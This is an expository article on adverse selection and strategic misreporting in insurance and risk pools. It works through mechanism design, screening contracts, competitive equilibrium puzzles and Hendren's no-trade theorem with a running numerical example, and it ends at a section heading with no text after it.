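# Strategic misreporting in insurance and risk pooling: what mechanism design can and cannot do about it

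## Why a risk pool depends on what its members report

In risk pooling, people or firms agree to bear one another's losses. Insurance is the commercial form, in which a company takes on its customers' losses in return for premiums. In both, the terms depend on facts that members know better than whoever runs the pool, such as how likely they are to suffer a loss, and a member can often gain by misreporting them. A member's *type* is what it privately knows about itself. Mechanism design, a branch of economics that draws on game theory, studies how to write rules for people who have such knowledge and use it in their own interest.

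Most of the arithmetic uses one small example, in which each member has wealth 100 and may lose 75 of it. The probability of loss is 0.2 for a low-risk member and 0.5 for a high-risk member, and losses are independent across members. Each member values a final wealth of w at √w, so an extra unit of wealth adds less value the more a member already has. Members are therefore risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average.

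### What two members gain by pooling

A low-risk member who stays alone has an average wealth of 85 and an expected utility of 0.8 × √100 + 0.2 × √25 = 9. A certain wealth of 81 would give the same utility, since √81 = 9, so the member would give up as much as 4 in average wealth to avoid the risk.

Now suppose two low-risk members agree to pool their wealth after any losses and split it equally. With probability 0.64 neither has a loss and each keeps 100. With probability 0.32 one of them does, the total is 125, and each gets 62.5. With probability 0.04 both do, and each is left with 25. Expected utility rises to about 9.13, the equivalent of a sure 83.4. Average wealth is still 85, but the chance of ending up with 25 falls from 0.2 to 0.04. Flåm (2002) writes in *Pooling, Pricing and Trading of Risks*, "Lucky agents can help unlucky ones". When all members face the same odds, equal division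 is also the least risky way to share, according to Bourlès and Henriet (2012) in *Risk-sharing Contracts with Asymmetric Information*.

For pooling to help, the losses must have a finite average. Researchers have modeled natural disasters, cyber losses and pandemics with losses so extreme that the average doesn't settle at any number. Take a loss that exceeds any size x with probability 1/(1 + x). A member alone loses more than 10 with probability 1/11, or 9.1%. A member who takes half of two such independent losses is more likely to lose over 10, because this happens whenever either loss exceeds 20, which alone has probability 9.3%. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (Miao, Chen and Li, 2026) extends this kind of result to losses that a common shock pushes up together, and gives conditions under which every risk-sharing member faces a higher chance of exceeding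 any given loss. In the running example, nobody can lose more than 75, so the average is finite and pooling helps.

### Outside capital and the mutual pool

Two members cannot eliminate all their risk by sharing it. Their total wealth may be 200, 125 or 50, and whatever they agree, they have only that total to divide. Uncertainty about a group's total wealth, which sharing cannot remove, is called *aggregate risk*.

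An insurer with outside capital can take on the members' risk. Suppose it sells both low-risk members full cover at the fair premium, which equals the average payout per member, 0.2 × 75 = 15. Each member then has 85 for certain. The insurer collects 30 and pays out 0, 75 or 150. Its payouts average 30, but 36% of the time they exceed the premiums, by 45 or 120, and its shareholders' capital covers the difference.

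| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of loss | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fair premium for full cover | 15 | 37.5 |
| Expected utility alone | 9 | 7.5 |
| Sure wealth worth as much as staying alone | 81 | 56.25 |
| Sure wealth worth as much as an equal split with one member of the same type | 83.4 | 59.3 |
| Wealth with full cover at the fair premium | 85 | 62.5 |

Bourlès and Henriet distinguish an insurer from a mutual pool by their budget constraints. An insurer's budget must balance on average, while a mutual pool's must balance in every outcome, because nobody outside the pool can cover a shortfall or take a surplus. The pool therefore has less room to reward honesty, because whatever a member's report earns or costs them must come from or go to another member who is also reporting.

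The lack of capital also makes members quicker to leave. *Conformal Risk Sharing* (Kazlauskaite, 2026) is about peer-to-peer insurance, in which participants fund each other's losses directly. A conventional insurer covers extreme years with reserves and reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves), but in a peer-to-peer pool the members must cover them. Those who think their worst-case bill is too high will leave, and if the low-risk members leave first, the pool can unravel.

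### Borch's mutuality principle

Economists call an allocation of a pool's resources *efficient* when no change could make one member better off without making another worse off. In *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties*, Karl Borch worked out what efficiency requires when two insurance companies with independent claims negotiate a treaty to share those claims.

Let y₁ and y₂ be the two parties' final wealth in some outcome, and let u₁′(y₁) and u₂′(y₂) be their marginal utilities, meaning how much a little extra wealth is worth to each. Efficiency requires the ratio u₂′(y₂)/u₁′(y₁) to be the same number k in every outcome. If the ratio were higher in outcome A than in outcome B, party 1 could promise party 2 a little wealth in A in exchange for a suitable amount in B, and both would be better off. Once k is fixed, there is only one way to split each level of total wealth, because moving wealth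 from party 1 to party 2 raises party 1's marginal utility and lowers party 2's.

It follows that each member's final wealth depends only on the group's total wealth, a result called the *mutuality principle*. In the two-member example, if only one house burns, the total is 125 whichever house it is, so an efficient rule must give each member the same final wealth in both cases. With square-root utility, the ratio of marginal utilities is √(y₁/y₂), and holding it constant means that each member receives a fixed fraction of the total.

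Borch thought it remarkable that the form of the efficient treaty depends only on the parties' attitudes to risk. The probabilities of loss affect only the choice of k, which determines who gets the better of the deal and is therefore what the parties dispute. *Optimal Risk Exchanges*, a later paper in the same tradition, shows that only one efficient agreement remains if no company may profit at the others' expense in the long run, as measured by an agreed method of pricing risk. To apply this fairness requirement, though, the companies need to know what each one's risks are worth. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, had concluded that the parties must negotiate to reach an efficient allocation, since trading at given prices does not generally produce one.

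All of this assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. If two members disagree about how likely an outcome is, they will want to bet on it, and each member's share will no longer depend only on the total. Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, defended the assumption for reinsurance, where companies are supposed to deal in utmost good faith and "no information is hidden". It is a demanding assumption for most other pools.

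### Four things a member can misreport

The most familiar lie concerns the probability of loss. Suppose an insurer sells full cover at the fair premium for whatever type the customer reports. An honest high-risk member pays 37.5 and ends with 62.5. A high-risk member who claims to be low-risk pays 15 and ends with 85, and the insurer loses an average of 22.5 on the contract. Borch saw the same problem between companies. If one company wants to bring a contract into the pool, the other may suspect it of understating the chance of a claim and insist that it keep part of the contract as proof of good faith.

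Members can also misrepresent how much they fear a loss. A low-risk member with square-root utility would pay up to 19 for full cover, since that would leave them with 81, which is what staying outside the pool is worth to them. A risk-neutral member with the same odds would pay no more than 15. If the insurer has the power to set its price, a risk-averse customer therefore has a reason to understate their fear of losses. Borch found in a bargaining model that the less risk-averse a company is, the better the terms it can get from its partner. Flåm notes that efficient sharing requires members to reveal their true preferences, and leaves open whether the procedure still works when members communicate strategically.

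A member may lie about its exposure, the risk it brings to the pool. *The Effect of Market Power on Risk-Sharing* (Anthropelos, 2012) studies institutions that agree to apply the efficient sharing rule to whatever risks they submit. When the institutions care only about the average and variance of their wealth, submitting their true exposure is never the best choice. Each does better by declaring only a fraction of its own risk and also claiming some exposure to the risks the others submitted.

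Finally, members can lie about whether they had a loss. Full cover pays 75 to anyone who can convincingly fake a loss, which is why insurers audit claims. In a two-member pool, the other member pays for the false claim. If neither has had a loss but one reports one, the equal split transfers 37.5 from the honest member to the liar, who finishes with 137.5.

Moral hazard is a different problem from misreporting, because a member who stops locking the door once covered has raised the probability of a loss without saying anything false. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) distinguishes the problem of getting people to share information honestly from that of getting them to make a proper effort when others can't observe it. He calls the whole honesty problem adverse selection, but in insurance the term usually has a narrower meaning, the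 tendency of an offer to attract those who cost the most to cover. Suppose cover is offered at a premium of 26.25, the average cost in a population split evenly between low-risk and high-risk members. Even if nobody lies, low-risk members stay away because they would pay at most 19, while high-risk members, who would pay up to 43.75, accept the offer.

### Mechanisms and two strengths of honesty

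A *mechanism* is a rule that sets premiums, payouts or shares based on members' reports. It is *incentive compatible* if no member gains by misreporting. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes how the concept became central to the field.

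The condition has a stronger and a weaker form. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if reporting honestly is best for each member whatever the others report. It is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if reporting honestly is best on average, given that the others are honest. Under the weaker form, a member needs some idea of what the others would honestly report and has to trust them to report it.

Myerson gives an example, from trade rather than insurance, of a rule that is Bayesian incentive compatible but not strategy-proof. A seller values an object at 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at 100 or 20, each with even odds, and neither knows the other's value. If a mediator sets the price halfway between the two reported values, a seller whose value is 0 expects a profit of 30 from honesty and 45 from claiming 80. So the mediator changes the rule. A seller who reports 0 and a buyer who reports 100 are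 both eager to trade, and they trade at 50. If only one side is eager, the sale goes through with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager side a profit of 20. The seller whose value is 0 now expects 33.3 from either report, so honesty is a best choice. But if this seller overhears that the buyer has reported 100, claiming 80 brings an expected profit of 66.7, against 50 for the truth. Under the new rule, there is also a one in twelve chance that a sale that would have benefited both sides doesn't happen.

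A mechanism that gets members to report honestly is of little use if people won't join. A mechanism is *individually rational* if it leaves every member at least as well off as staying out. In the running example, it must give a low-risk member an expected utility of at least 9 and a high-risk member at least 7.5. Bourlès and Henriet impose this condition once members know their own type but not their partner's. A low-risk member therefore decides whether to join knowing their odds are good, and may refuse a pool that looked attractive before anyone knew their type.

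If members' types were public, a pool could be both efficient and individually rational. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) proves a stronger result for institutions that measure risk in a way that rewards diversification: there is always an allocation from which no subgroup can profitably break away. Problems arise when the pool has to rely on members to report their types.

### The revelation principle

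A pool could ask its members for information in many ways, including questionnaires, auctions, several rounds of bargaining, or a menu of contracts. The *revelation principle* makes it unnecessary to examine each mechanism separately. If members reach an outcome in equilibrium under any mechanism, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone, then an incentive compatible mechanism that simply asks for their types can reach the same outcome.

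To prove this, suppose that in the original mechanism a member i of type tᵢ sends the message sᵢ(tᵢ), true or false, and that the messages lead to the outcome h(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ)). In a new mechanism, each member reports a type, and the rule h is applied to the messages that the reported types would have sent. A member who misreports a type gets the outcome that the other type's message would have produced in the original mechanism. The member could have sent that message there but preferred not to. Since "nobody can gain by lying to himself", as Myerson puts it, honesty is a best choice in the new mechanism.

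If people with bad backs habitually write "occasional discomfort" on a health questionnaire, the insurer can replace it with a form that asks directly about bad backs and treat a "yes" exactly as it used to treat "occasional discomfort". Answering honestly then no longer puts people at a disadvantage, and everyone gets the same policy as before.

The principle implies that if an impossibility result rules out achieving some goal with any incentive compatible mechanism of this simple kind, no more complicated procedure can achieve it in equilibrium either.

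The revelation principle has conditions, one of which is that any type of applicant can imitate any other. Suppose a medical test stops high-risk applicants from passing as low-risk, though they can pass as medium-risk, and medium-risk applicants can pass as low-risk. The insurer wants to give cheap cover only to the medium and low risks. If it gives cheap cover to everyone who reports "medium" or "low", the high risks will report "medium". If it gives cheap cover only to those who report "low", the medium risks will lie and the high risks can't, so the insurer reaches its goal, but only because some applicants misreport. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) credits Green and Laffont (1986) with first noticing that the principle can fail in this way. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when the principle fails, finding the best mechanism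 is NP-hard even with only two possible outcomes, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

Whoever runs the mechanism must also be able to commit to it. Members may worry that admitting to high risk this year will raise their premium next year. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) explains that when the designer can make only short-term contracts, it is no longer enough to consider only mechanisms in which people report truthfully. Audits also require commitment. In the model of *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019), the prospect of a check deters people from lying, so the designer has to keep paying for checks that never catch anyone.

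The principle also does not guarantee that members will settle on the honest equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the same mechanism may have other equilibria with worse outcomes.

The honest mechanism can still be a bad one. When the insurer charges the fair premium for the reported type, every customer reports low risk and pays 15. The equivalent honest mechanism charges everybody 15, whatever they report. Nobody has a reason to lie, but if half the customers are high-risk, the insurer loses an average of 11.25 per customer. To stay solvent, the insurer has to design a low-risk contract that high-risk members would turn down.

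## Contracts that lead people to reveal how risky they are

High-risk people value cover more than low-risk people do, because they expect to need it more often. An insurer that can't observe risk can use this by offering two policies, one with full cover at a high price and one with partial cover at a low price. A high-risk customer who buys the cheap policy saves on the premium but stays exposed to a loss that is quite likely. If the cheap policy covers little enough, high-risk customers prefer the expensive one, and each customer's choice reveals their risk. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) calls this "screening through self-selection".

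### The two incentive constraints

Suppose the low-risk policy costs m and pays c after a loss, while the high-risk policy costs M and pays C. Customers pay the premium whether or not they have a loss. In the running example, a high-risk customer prefers the high-risk policy if

0.5√(100 − M) + 0.5√(25 − M + C) ≥ 0.5√(100 − m) + 0.5√(25 − m + c),

and a low-risk customer prefers the low-risk policy if

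0.8√(100 − m) + 0.2√(25 − m + c) ≥ 0.8√(100 − M) + 0.2√(25 − M + C).

The incentive constraints require each type of customer to prefer the policy designed for them. If an insurer offered both types full cover at their own fair premiums, only the high-risk constraint would fail, because everyone would choose the cheaper low-risk policy. The insurer therefore has to make that policy less attractive to high-risk customers. It gains nothing by cutting the cover in the high-risk policy, because low-risk customers have no reason to misreport their risk to get it.

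Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, worked out what competing insurers would sell. In their model, insurers care only about average profit, new ones can enter freely, and each customer buys at most one policy. Competition then makes each policy break even. High-risk customers get full cover for 37.5 and end with 62.5 for certain, a utility of 7.91. Low-risk customers get as much fairly priced cover as the insurer can sell them without tempting the high-risk customers away, so c must satisfy

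0.5√(100 − 0.2c) + 0.5√(25 + 0.8c) = √62.5.

The solution is a policy that pays about 12.9 towards a loss of 75, for a premium of about 2.6. A low-risk customer who buys it has 97.4 if nothing happens and 35.3 after a loss. Their expected utility is 9.08, compared with 9 for no insurance and 9.22 for full cover at the fair premium. If an insurer instead offered 20 of cover for a premium of 4, high-risk customers' expected utility from the policy would rise to 8.10. They would switch to it, and the insurer would lose 6 on each of them.

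At the solution, the high-risk constraint binds, meaning that its two sides are equal, while the low-risk constraint does not. Switching from the partial policy to the full one lowers utility by 1.96 if there is no loss and raises it by 1.96 if there is one. A high-risk customer, who has a 50% chance of a loss, is therefore indifferent between the two policies. A low-risk customer, who has a 20% chance, would lose 1.18 in utility on average by switching. Netzer and Scheuer (2012), in *A Game Theoretic Foundation of Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection*, prove that the same constraint binds in a more general version of the problem, whatever the exact shape of customers' risk aversion.

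Low-risk customers therefore bear the whole loss from preventing high-risk customers from posing as low-risk, even though nobody ends up doing so. Their policy is worth a certain wealth of 82.5 to them, compared with 85 if each customer's risk were public, and nobody else gains the 2.5 they lose. High-risk customers have 62.5, the same as they would if there were no low-risk customers. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if high-risk customers admitted their risk, low-risk customers would gain and nobody would lose.

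Insurers with many types of customer often start with the policies they want to sell and then have to find premiums for them. Andraos and Ghossoub (2026), in *Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection*, determine when premiums exist that would lead every type to choose the policy meant for it. In their model, the value of cover, in money, doesn't depend on a customer's wealth. With two types, the difference between the premiums must be at least what the low-risk type would pay for the extra cover and at most what the high-risk type would pay. Suitable premiums therefore exist exactly when the high-risk type values the extra cover at least as much as the low-risk type does. With more types, the insurer has to consider every cycle in which one type takes a second type's cover, the second takes a third's, and so on back to the first. Suitable premiums exist if no such exchange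 would raise the total value that the types place on their cover.

For standard policies, Andraos and Ghossoub reduce this to a simple check. When customer types are ordered from those who value cover least to those who value it most, the deductible, the part of a loss that customers pay themselves before the insurance starts, must never rise from one type to the next. In policies that pay a fixed share of every loss, that share must never fall, and in policies with a maximum payout, the maximum must never fall.

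### When competition has no stable outcome

An insurer could also stop screening and sell everyone full cover at the average cost. If a fraction λ of customers are low-risk, each customer ends with 62.5 + 22.5λ. Low-risk customers can get the equivalent of 81 by staying out, so they accept only if λ is at least about 0.82, and they prefer this policy to the 12.9 of fairly priced cover only if λ is at least 0.89. At the average price, each unit of cover costs them more than their own risk warrants, so they would rather buy partial cover and would accept it at a somewhat lower λ. The best partial policy at that price beats the 12.9 of fairly priced cover once λ exceeds about 0.85.

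Rothschild and Stiglitz define an equilibrium as a set of policies that don't lose money and leave no room for a profitable new one. Suppose low-risk customers are 90% of the market, so the average probability of loss is 0.23. If insurers are selling the two separate policies, a new insurer can offer everyone 48 of cover for a premium of 11.3. Both types prefer this to their current policies, and the insurer makes a profit because the cover costs it only 11.04 per customer on average. So the separate policies are not an equilibrium in this market.

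Competitors will bring the price of the pooled policy down to 11.04. Another insurer can then offer 40 of cover for 8.8. Low-risk customers prefer this smaller policy (9.14 against 9.12), while high-risk customers prefer the larger one (8.52 against 8.65). The new insurer earns 0.8 on each low-risk customer. The insurers selling the pooled policy keep only the high-risk customers, each of whom pays 11.04 and costs 24. Economists call this cream-skimming, and Rothschild and Stiglitz show that it can make any pooled policy unsustainable, whatever the mix of customers. When there are enough low-risk customers, no set of policies that insurers could offer would last.

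Rothschild and Stiglitz said they had no simple intuitive explanation for this. They suggested that what an insurer learns from a customer's choice depends on which other policies are on sale. The cream-skimmer relies on its rivals' policy to keep high-risk customers away, but makes that policy unprofitable by taking its low-risk customers.

An equilibrium is least likely to exist when high-risk customers are few or when the two types have similar risks, since it then costs low-risk people little to share a policy with the others. When probabilities of loss vary continuously across the population, there are always people similar enough to be worth pooling, and Rothschild and Stiglitz report that an equilibrium never exists. They also found that their assumption that each insurer sells a single policy matters, though they had thought it harmless. An insurer that offers a menu of policies can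 use the profit on one to cover the loss on another, and such a menu may displace the separate policies when no single policy could. In the running example, the equilibrium disappears when the share of low-risk customers reaches about 85% if each insurer sells one policy, and about 79% if insurers can offer menus.

### Wilson's answer, and that of Miyazaki and Spence

Charles Wilson proposed that insurers think one step ahead, and offer a new policy only if it would still make money after rivals had withdrawn the policies it made unprofitable. The cream-skimming offer of 40 for 8.8 fails this test. Once rivals withdraw the pooled policy, high-risk customers switch to the new one, raising its average cost to 9.2, and the insurer loses 0.4 per customer. Under Wilson's definition, the pooled policy that low-risk customers like best is therefore an equilibrium whenever the separate policies are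 not.

Rothschild and Stiglitz criticized the concept as a "peculiar halfway house" because, under it, insurers respond to a newcomer by dropping policies but never by adding any. They also saw no reason for a small firm in a competitive market to consider how everyone else would react to it. John Riley instead assumed that insurers expect rivals to respond with new policies. Under that assumption, the two separate policies survive whatever the mix of customers.

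Miyazaki and Spence combined Wilson's foresight with menus of contracts. Their solution maximizes the expected utility of low-risk customers, subject to the incentive constraints and to the menu breaking even as a whole. It may include a subsidy from low-risk to high-risk customers, which low-risk customers are willing to pay because it makes high-risk customers less tempted to lie. With 90% low-risk customers, the best menu gives high-risk customers full cover for 26.3, which is 11.2 less than it costs. Each low-risk customer gets 44.3 of cover for 10.1, of which only about 1.25 pays for the subsidy because there are so few high-risk customers. The subsidy more than triples the cover that low-risk customers can have.

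The table assumes that 90% of customers are low-risk and shows the certain wealth that each type would value as much as what they get.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 81.00 | 56.25 |
| Separate policies, each breaking even | 82.53 | 62.50 |
| One pooled policy, 48 of cover for 11.04 | 83.17 | 74.85 |
| Menu with a cross-subsidy | 83.24 | 73.73 |
| Full cover at fair premiums, types public | 85.00 | 62.50 |

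Netzer and Scheuer show that, under a mild condition on preferences, there is no subsidy until the low-risk share of the market reaches a threshold, and above it the subsidy grows with that share. In the example, the threshold is 79%, the same share at which the equilibrium with menus disappears. So when low-risk customers are between 79% and 85% of the market, single-policy competition has an equilibrium, but it is inefficient because a subsidized menu would make both types better off.

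Later work tried to derive this outcome from an explicit game instead of building foresight into the definition of equilibrium. In Netzer and Scheuer's game, insurers announce their menus, see what the others have announced, and may then leave the market before customers choose. An equilibrium always exists, but when leaving is free there are far too many, including some in which insurers make large profits because rivals threaten to stay in the market if anyone undercuts. If leaving has a small cost, only the Miyazaki–Spence menu remains. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for the Wilson Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Mimra and Wambach, 2011) lets insurers withdraw individual policies instead. An equilibrium again always exists, but profitable agreements among insurers can survive alongside the competitive one. Letting insurers back out therefore guarantees an equilibrium but allows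 something close to collusion, unless a further assumption rules it out.

Picard (2009), in *Participating insurance contracts and the Rothschild-Stiglitz equilibrium puzzle*, keeps the original timing and changes the policies. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, can pay dividends in good years and ask for extra premiums in bad ones. Suppose mutuals sell the subsidized menu on these terms and a rival lures away the low-risk customers. The high-risk customers lose their subsidy and the value of their policy drops from 73.7 to 62.5, so they will follow the low-risk customers to any policy they value above 62.5. The best fairly priced policy that would not attract them is the old one with 12.9 of cover, which low-risk customers like less than the policy they already have. The rival therefore stays away, and the mutual never has to ask for the extra premium. Picard's model predicts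 that mutuals should be common where one type of customer subsidizes another. Mutuals had 24% of the world insurance market at the end of 2006, which is at least compatible with the prediction, though they may be popular for many other reasons.

### An insurer without competitors

A monopolist that knew each customer's risk would sell everyone full cover, charging low-risk customers 19 and high-risk customers 43.75, the most that each would pay. *Monopoly, Non-linear Pricing and Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz, 1977) examines the case where the monopolist cannot observe risk. High-risk customers still get full cover. Low-risk customers get either no cover or partial cover at a price that leaves them no better off than without insurance.

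How much cover the monopolist sells to low-risk customers depends on their share of the market. Selling them more cover raises the profit on each of them, but it also makes their policy more attractive to high-risk customers, so the insurer has to cut the price of full cover to stop high-risk customers from switching. In the running example, if fewer than about 74% of customers are low-risk, the monopolist sells them nothing and charges high-risk customers 43.75 for full cover. At 90%, it sells low-risk customers 45 of cover for 12.5 and high-risk customers full cover for 28.2. It earns 3.5 on each low-risk customer and loses 9.3 on each high-risk one, for an average profit of 2.2 per customer. A single full-cover policy priced at 19 would earn an average of only 1.75.

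Customers may also differ in how much they fear a loss. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) object that the Rothschild–Stiglitz model lets people differ in only one respect, despite evidence that private information has several dimensions. Ghossoub, Li and Shi (2025), in *Optimal Insurance in a Monopoly*, study the case in which the insurer knows a customer's odds of a loss but not their attitude to risk. The insurer must keep more risk-averse customers from posing as less risk-averse ones. The solution resembles Stiglitz's: the most risk-averse type gets full cover, others get less, and the least risk-averse type gains nothing from buying. But the more risk-averse customers are generally more profitable, since they pay more and cost no more to cover. When risk itself is hidden, the people who most want insurance also make the most claims, and in earlier models with a continuous range of risks, insurers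 earned the highest profits on customers in the middle.

Ghossoub and colleagues also consider a fixed cost of providing each policy, such as the cost of administration. The insurer then drops the policies meant for the least risk-averse customers and leaves the rest of the menu unchanged. If the cost is high enough, the insurer sells nothing.

Hidden attitudes and hidden risks also have different effects on prices. In *Optimal Insurance Menu Design under the Expected-Value Premium Principle* (Han and Li, 2026), the insurer sets a markup over expected claims for each reported type, and customers then choose how much cover to buy. If only attitudes are hidden, the best markup is the same for everyone. If risks are hidden, and policies pay everything above a deductible, the markup falls as risk rises, which gives high-risk customers a discount for identifying themselves. Han and Li explain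 that knowing customers' risk is more useful to the insurer than knowing their attitudes, because risk directly affects its claim costs.

Health insurance customers privately learn how likely they are to fall ill and, later, how ill they are. *Price Impact of Health Insurance* (Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, 2025) models a monopolist insurer that faces both kinds of private information and is so large that its customers' demand for treatment affects hospital prices. The best policies offer patients at most two options: full access to hospital services with a high out-of-pocket payment, or restricted access with a low one. Some patients with restricted access want more treatment at the price they pay, but the insurer refuses it. The insurer rations treatment to keep hospital prices down, and in the model private information alone would not lead it to do so. The insurer's influence on hospital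 prices has an ambiguous overall effect on coverage, because higher prices make claims more expensive but also make people more eager to have insurance.

### Customers who secretly buy several policies

Partial cover deters high-risk customers only if they can't buy the rest elsewhere. Rothschild and Stiglitz defended their assumption that each customer buys only one policy by noting that many real policies are void if the customer has another, or pay only for losses that no other policy covers. But an insurer can enforce such terms only if it knows about the other policies.

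*Bilateral Information Disclosure in Adverse Selection Markets with Nonexclusive Competition* (Kosenko, Stiglitz and Yun, 2022) shows what happens when customers can secretly buy cover from more than one insurer. Some insurer will always be willing to sell extra cover at the high-risk price, because it can't lose on average at that price whoever buys. In the running example, a high-risk customer can take the low-risk policy, which provides 12.9 of cover for 2.6, and secretly buy the other 62.1 for 31.1. The customer ends up with 66.4 for certain instead of 62.5, and the insurer that sold the low-risk policy loses about 3.9 on average. So the separate policies are no longer an equilibrium, even when there are many high-risk customers.

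A rival could draw low-risk customers away from a pooled policy with secret top-ups too. If 90% of customers are low-risk, everyone could buy 48 of cover for 11.04, and high-risk customers could secretly add 27 for 13.5, leaving them with 75.5 whether or not they had a loss. But a rival could offer 40 of cover for 8.8, only to people with no pooled cover. A high-risk customer who accepted and secretly topped up would have only 73.7, so only low-risk customers would accept. Kosenko and colleagues prove that no competitive equilibrium exists if some insurers always disclose their sales to each other and others never do.

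The proposal is to have insurers share information selectively. The rival's offer works only because the rival can enforce its condition. If high-risk customers could combine the rival's 40 of cover with 8 of pooled cover and the usual top-up, they would have 75.9, so they would accept the offer too and the rival would lose money. The insurers selling pooled cover also need enough information to stop anyone from buying more than 48 of it in total.

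To achieve both, each of these insurers asks customers to name their other insurers, and passes on what it knows about a customer's purchases to every insurer the customer did *not* name. A customer who wants to combine the rival's policy with pooled cover names the rival to the pooled insurer, which then tells the rival nothing. Suppose instead that a customer tries to buy 24 of pooled cover from each of three insurers, A, B and C, telling A about B but hiding C. A reports its own sale and B's to C. C adds its own sale, sees a total of 72, and cancels its policy.

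This arrangement works only if customers can prove that they have a policy but not that they lack one. If they could prove the latter, the rival would demand the proof and cream-skimming would work again. When this condition holds, Kosenko and colleagues show that the only allocation that can last is the pooled policy that low-risk customers like best, with a top-up for the high-risk. It is also efficient, given that nobody can prevent secret sales. Low-risk customers can still be worse off than under exclusive policies. In the running example, if they are less than about 56% of the market, even a little cover at the average price costs more than it is worth to them, so they go without insurance, whereas exclusive policies would have given them 12.9 of cover.

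Attar, Mariotti and Salanié (2019), in *Regulating Insurance Markets*, propose that when customers can buy from several insurers, a regulator should penalize insurers that use the profits on one contract to subsidize another. Each layer of cover then has a fair price given the people who buy it, such as 0.23 per unit for the first 48 units and 0.5 per unit for the next 27. A planner who could observe neither customers' types nor their purchases could not make everyone better off. Where insurers can stop customers from buying elsewhere, however, the same penalty would rule out the Miyazaki–Spence menu, which, when low-risk customers are numerous, makes both types better off than separate policies do.

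## When private knowledge of risk prevents any insurance

In the two-type market, high-risk customers always get full cover at a price that matches their risk. But real insurers often refuse to sell to high-risk people at all. Between 2007 and 2009, the four largest US health insurers turned down one in seven applications from people buying their own policies. Between 12% and 23% of 65-year-old Americans have health conditions that would stop them from buying long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and professional care at home. The law generally lets these insurers charge more for higher risks, yet they reject people instead of quoting a higher price. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, argues that for some groups no price would work, because the people who accepted it would always cost the insurer more than they paid.

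### How a market unravels

Suppose that members still have wealth of 100 and may lose 75, but their probabilities of loss are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An insurer offers 10 of cover for a premium of 5, which would exactly pay for the claims if everyone bought it. People with a probability of loss below about 0.35 decline. The rest have an average probability of 0.67, so the insurer loses an average of 1.73 per customer. If it raises the premium, the least risky of the remaining customers leave, and the average claim rises too.

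| Premium for 10 of cover | Lowest probability of loss among buyers | Average payout per buyer | Insurer's loss per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 6.73 | 1.73 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 7.75 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 8.38 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 9.12 | 0.12 |
| 9.5 | 0.91 | 9.54 | 0.04 |

The loss shrinks but never turns into a profit. At a premium of 10, the cover is worth nothing to anybody.

George Akerlof described this kind of unraveling in 1970. In his model, the product is fixed, and nobody trades it if buyers' willingness to pay is always below the average cost of serving those who would buy. But an insurer can also change the product, either by selling less cover or by offering a menu of policies with different deductibles and letting customers sort themselves. Hendren's theorem gives the condition under which neither change makes trade possible.

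### The no-trade theorem

Everyone in Hendren's model has the same wealth w, possible loss l and utility function u. They differ only in their probability of loss p, which each person knows privately. Let A(p) be the average probability of loss among people at least as risky as type p, and let r be u′(w − l) divided by u′(w), the value of an extra unit of wealth after a loss relative to its value without one. Hendren considers every mechanism that is incentive compatible and individually rational and doesn't lose money overall. Competing insurers and monopolists both face these constraints, so the result doesn't depend on how insurers compete.

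The theorem states that no such mechanism gives anyone any cover if and only if, for every type p below 1,

r × p/(1 − p) ≤ A(p)/(1 − A(p)).

The left side is the most that type p would pay for a very small amount of cover, measured as the wealth they would give up if they had no loss for each extra unit they would receive if they had one. A risk-neutral person with a 0.5 probability of loss would give up at most one unit. With square-root utility, marginal utility is 1/(2√w), which is twice as high at a wealth of 25 as at 100, so a member with the same odds whose loss would reduce their wealth from 100 to 25 would give up as many as two.

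The right side is what the insurer has to charge to break even when everyone at least as risky as type p buys the same cover. The insurer can't avoid serving the riskier types, because any cover that appeals to one type appeals even more to those at higher risk. In the example, people with a probability of 0.5 or more have an average probability of 0.75. The insurer therefore pays one unit to three-quarters of them and has to collect 3 units from each of the others, but the type with a probability of 0.5 will pay only 2.

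When probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the left side, which is what a person would pay, is 2p/(1 − p), and the right side, which is what the insurer needs, is (1 + p)/(1 − p). The right side is always larger by exactly 1. At a probability of 0.9, a person would pay 18 and the insurer needs 19. The insurer therefore can't sell any contract, even though every member with a probability between 0 and 1 would buy full cover at their own fair price.

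The example only just meets the condition. If the loss were 80 instead of 75, marginal utility would be 2.24 times as high after a loss as before it, and people whose probability of loss is above 0.81 would pay enough for a small amount of cover to make it profitable.

### Why a menu doesn't help

In any incentive compatible menu, riskier people take at least as much cover as less risky people, so the menu can be treated as a stack of layers. All buyers take the bottom layer. Slightly riskier people add a second layer, as does everyone riskier than them, and so on. The price of each layer has to pay for the average risk of everyone who buys it, but it cannot be more than the least risky of them will pay. When the no-trade condition holds, the most that the least risky buyer will pay is never enough. Higher layers are even harder to sell at a profit, because people value additional cover less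 when they already have some.

*Supplement to "Private Information and Insurance Rejections"* (Hendren 2013) gives the formal proof. It supposes that the most profitable menu offers different contracts to different types. The insurer could then reduce the cover of the group with the most cover, while leaving the least risky person in that group as well off as before. Under the no-trade condition, this change would raise profits, which contradicts the assumption that the menu was already the most profitable. The most profitable menu must therefore be a single contract for everyone. But a single contract loses money, because the least risky person won't pay the average cost of the whole population.

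### Why some people must be almost certain to have a loss

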